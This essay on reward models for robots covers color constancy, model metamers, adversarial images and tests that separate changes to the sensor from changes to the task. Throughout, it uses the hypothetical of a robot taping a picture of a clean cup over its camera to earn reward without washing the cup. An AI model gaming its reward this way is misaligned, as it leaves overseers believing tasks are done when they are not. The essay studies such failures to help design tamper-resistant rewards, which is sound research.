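The numbers in this example are made up. Two reward models each give 1 point when they classify a cup as clean, and the newer one has better color constancy. A robot starts with a dirty cup and has three options.

| What the robot does | How often the cup ends up clean | Average reward, older model | Average reward, newer model |
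|---|---|---|---|
| Washes the cup | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Changes the lamp | 0% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Tapes a picture of a clean cup over the lens | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Better constancy has cut false rewards under changed lighting from 10% to 2%. But the robot's best choice is still to put the picture in front of the lens. If it can't reach the lens, its best choice is to wash the cup, as it was with the older model.

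The improvement could matter early in training. Suppose the robot can't reach the lens and washes the cup in only 5% of its attempts. With the older model, the robot then gets more reward on average for changing the lamp (0.10) than for trying to wash (0.05), so it may never learn to wash. With the newer model, it gets only 0.02 for changing the lamp, so trying to wash is the better choice from the start.

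Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the lamp has 50 settings, and each one either always fools a model or never does. Five settings fool the older model and one fools the newer model, which gives the same averages of 10% and 2%. A robot that picks settings at random earns those averages, but one that finds a working setting can earn 1.00 every time from either model. Constancy tests should therefore report the worst case as well as the average. But random testing can easily miss the worst case. A tester who tried 10 of the 50 settings at random would miss the newer model's one bad setting 80% of the time.

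### Images that only the network treats as alike

In an ordinary constancy test, the experimenter changes something that people can discount, such as the lighting, and checks whether the network's response stays the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did the reverse in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They looked for changes that left a network's response the same and checked whether people could still recognize the object.

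They first recorded the activity at one layer of a network in response to a photograph, of a dog for example. Then they took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels, step by step, to reduce

mismatch = ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

Here a is the list of activity numbers for the photograph, a′ is the list for the altered noise, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If a is (3, 4) and a′ is (3, 3), the mismatch is 1/5, or 0.2.

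The researchers called the result a *model metamer*, after the physically different colors that look the same to people. They accepted it only if the network's activity for it matched the activity for the photograph far more closely than the activity for two random images would match, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. In these networks, each layer uses only the output of earlier ones, so a match at one layer produces a match at every later layer. A reward computed from any of those layers would be about the same for the metamer as for the photograph.

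People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing is right about 6% of the time. They could recognize metamers from the early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. But for all ten standard vision networks, recognition declined through the layers and was close to chance at the last ones. Many metamers from the last layers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

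Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to fool it, made the metamers easier for people to recognize. But people were still much worse at recognizing metamers from the late layers than ordinary photographs.

The metamer test and tests of invariance miss opposite failures. A network that outputs 7 for every image passes any test of invariance but fails the metamer test completely, because all images are metamers for it. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that merely copied its input would pass the metamer test, though it would have no constancy.

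People might also have private blind spots that we can't find because we can't run this kind of search on a brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference between people and networks. Changes to training and design made the networks' metamers easier for people to recognize, so recognition doesn't seem to require such blind spots.

### What equal scores on natural images leave open

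Two networks with the same constancy score on natural images may be insensitive to very different changes in an image. Feather and colleagues found that other networks, like people, usually could not recognize one network's late-layer metamers. The metamers that were harder for people to recognize were also harder for other networks. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by its task.

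Ordinary tests don't detect these differences well. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 between how recognizable a network's metamers were and how well it handled distorted or unusual pictures on two benchmarks. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) points out that networks often disagree little or not at all about ordinary pictures of handwritten digits, so those pictures can't show which network is most like people.

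Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, found such differences between whole families of networks. They used 80 networks from 15 families to predict activity in people's visual cortex, then made 9,000 images that each left one family's predictions almost unchanged. They measured the change in prediction on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the average difference between the predictions for two unrelated photographs. The average change was 0.09 for the family an image was made for and 0.41 for the other families.

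A robot learns from its own reward model, so that model's blind spots are the ones that matter. Some images may receive a higher reward than real success would. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimized to raise a network's prediction of activity in a face-sensitive brain area. The prediction was about four times as high as for a photograph of a face. Capping the reward would limit this problem, but a fake could still get the maximum.

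A robot usually can't control every pixel its camera records, so it could show a reward model a metamer that looks like noise only by putting the image on a screen or changing the camera's data. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used images that contain object-like shapes instead. A search program adjusted the input to an image generator until two of four adversarially trained networks gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 such images.

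Each network agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority opinion of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The average across the four networks had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agreed with each person on each image, but one network could have agreed with people much more often than the others.

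The researchers also tested 17 networks that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The networks that best resisted tiny adversarial changes did not match people any better than the rest. Adversarial training only requires a network to be stable very close to its training images, and these images were further away.

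No known study correlates constancy scores with resistance to tampering. Reznik and colleagues' comparison is perhaps the closest. It shows that stability under tiny pixel changes doesn't predict human-like judgments on images found by a search. But they didn't measure stability under changes of light or viewpoint, and no agent was trying to earn a reward.

An engineer might remove some blind spots by giving a reward only when several different reward models agree that the task is done. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted each image to match several networks at once. With a group of convolutional networks, even late-layer metamers looked fairly natural and were recognizable, though networks, not people, judged this. Groups of transformers did less well. Requiring agreement would not stop a robot from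 taping up a picture of a clean cup, because any model that recognizes a clean cup will probably recognize a good photograph of one.

### Constancy that the reward doesn't use

Vision-language models often encode information that their answers don't use, so researchers should measure constancy in the reward itself and not only in the vision encoder. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question was about. Zhang tested six vision-language models on 83 pictures where the blur had barely affected the answer of one of them. Simple decoders attached to each model's vision encoder could tell blurred from clear pictures 72% to 79% of the time, but the most likely first word of the answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

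Some of those answers may have been right not to change, since a blurred dog is often still recognizable as a dog. And a decoder that detects blur hasn't necessarily found the information needed for the answer. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for that information directly. In three models, they could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers.

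### Should a reward share people's errors?

The most accurate reward is not always the most human-like one. In Flachot and colleagues' experiment on shades of gray, the network corrected for shadows much better than people did. A reward for painting a wall the right shade should use the network's estimate, even though it is less human-like. In the 2017 grasping experiment, where a hand in front of the camera fooled the human judges, a reward model with exactly human vision would probably have been fooled too.

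It isn't always clear which people to match, either. One commenter on Turner's essay quotes a 1960s comparison of 16 societies, in which American undergraduates saw the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other. San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion, so a reward model that matched the undergraduates would have learned an error that the foragers didn't make. The researchers suggested that growing up among rooms and buildings with square corners causes the illusion.

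Errors that a reward model shares with people are also harder to catch. An engineer reviewing the recordings will notice at once if the model accepts an image that looks like noise to people, but may approve a failed attempt that looks successful to both the model and people.

Human judgment still matters for defining the task. People decide which objects count as cups and how clean is clean enough, and a reward based on different standards will train the robot to do the wrong thing. Engineers therefore have good reason to match people's categories, but not people's mistakes about size, distance or shade.

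### Finding real objects by how they move

Perhaps an agent could use the regular behavior of objects to work out which things its goal should be about. The forum post *Half-baked idea* proposes a method of this kind. If an AI system watches a room full of animals through a camera, we want it to care about the animals, not their images.

In the video, the animals move continuously, at certain relative speeds, and have certain sizes. The post suggests that the system should search for the best model of the world that contains objects with similar properties, and then care about those objects, which would ideally be the animals.

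But the post also gives a counterexample. The system might find a model that contains only the camera's screen. Patches of pixels on the screen also move continuously and at the right relative speeds, so they would count as the objects, and the system's goals would be about pixels.

To rule this out, the post proposes choosing the model that contains the most objects with these properties. The room contains many things that the camera never shows, so a model of the room should contain more such objects than a model of the screen. This uses object permanence as a criterion, since an animal that walks out of view is still in the room after its patch of pixels is gone.

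The repair creates a new problem, because a system that looks for as many objects as possible could invent them. The post says the models need some limit on their complexity, but not what that limit should be. It suggests counting only the objects that contribute to a particular situation, but the system would still have to determine which ones do.

A commenter objected that the listed properties might also fit atoms or individual cells. This is a serious problem for a method that counts objects, since a room contains far more cells than animals. The post's answer is that people care about things they can easily interact with. In its example, everything in a video game is made of small balls, and the player wants to push boxes to a certain place. The player can move a box by walking into it but can't easily control each ball inside it, so the system should choose the boxes. But somebody would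 have to define "easily interact with" precisely, and the commenter thought the method already left too much work to the people who write the list of properties.

Even from a successful version, the system would learn only that its goal concerns animals and not pixels. It would still have to work out whether the animals on its camera are in the room or in a recording.

### Changing the sensor and the world separately

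A more direct test of what a reward refers to would be to vary what the sensor shows and the state of the task separately. The reward should stay the same when only what the sensor shows changes, and it should change when only the state of the task changes.

The lizard experiment by Heidari-Gorji and colleagues includes both parts of the test on a small scale, since one lizard kept the original surface and another sent the original light to the eye. For rewards, the test would also need to include changes that ordinary constancy experiments leave out, such as a covered lens or a recorded video.

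Suppose a dirty cup is in full view. In the first trial, the experimenter makes the lamp brighter. In the second, the robot tapes a picture of a clean cup over the lens. In the third, it does the same and then washes the real cup, which gets it clean 80% of the time. The table shows the average rewards we would expect from three simple designs, assuming each works as intended.

| What the reward depends on | Brighter lamp, cup still dirty | Picture over lens, cup still dirty | Picture over lens, robot washes cup |
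|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the cup in the image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cup's color, corrected for the lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent's belief, given the images and its own actions | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

A color constancy test would separate the first design from the others but might score the second and third the same. The trials with the picture separate those two. The camera's image is the same in both trials, so a reward can pass only by using other evidence, such as earlier images, another camera or a record of what the robot did.

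If everything that reaches the reward model, including its records, is the same in two situations, no design can respond to the difference between them. The best a model can do is withhold the reward until the robot provides a clear view of the cup. Experimenters should therefore hold one camera's image fixed and leave some other evidence available.

The test should also include a search for changes that cause the reward model to make errors, because a fixed list of lamps and camera angles would repeat the weakness of ordinary constancy tests. DeepMind (2019) describes a method that could be adapted for this. A program uses a learned model of the environment to generate hypothetical behavior, people label that behavior with rewards, and a reward model is trained on the labels. Engineers deploy an agent only once the reward model can predict rewards and unsafe states. A similar program could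 search for robot actions that raise the robot's reward without cleaning the cup.

The search can only find what the model of the environment can represent. DeepMind's model learned from random behavior or safe demonstrations, and a robot moving at random is unlikely to tape a picture over a lens. The experimenters would probably have to demonstrate some forms of tampering before the search could find variations on them.
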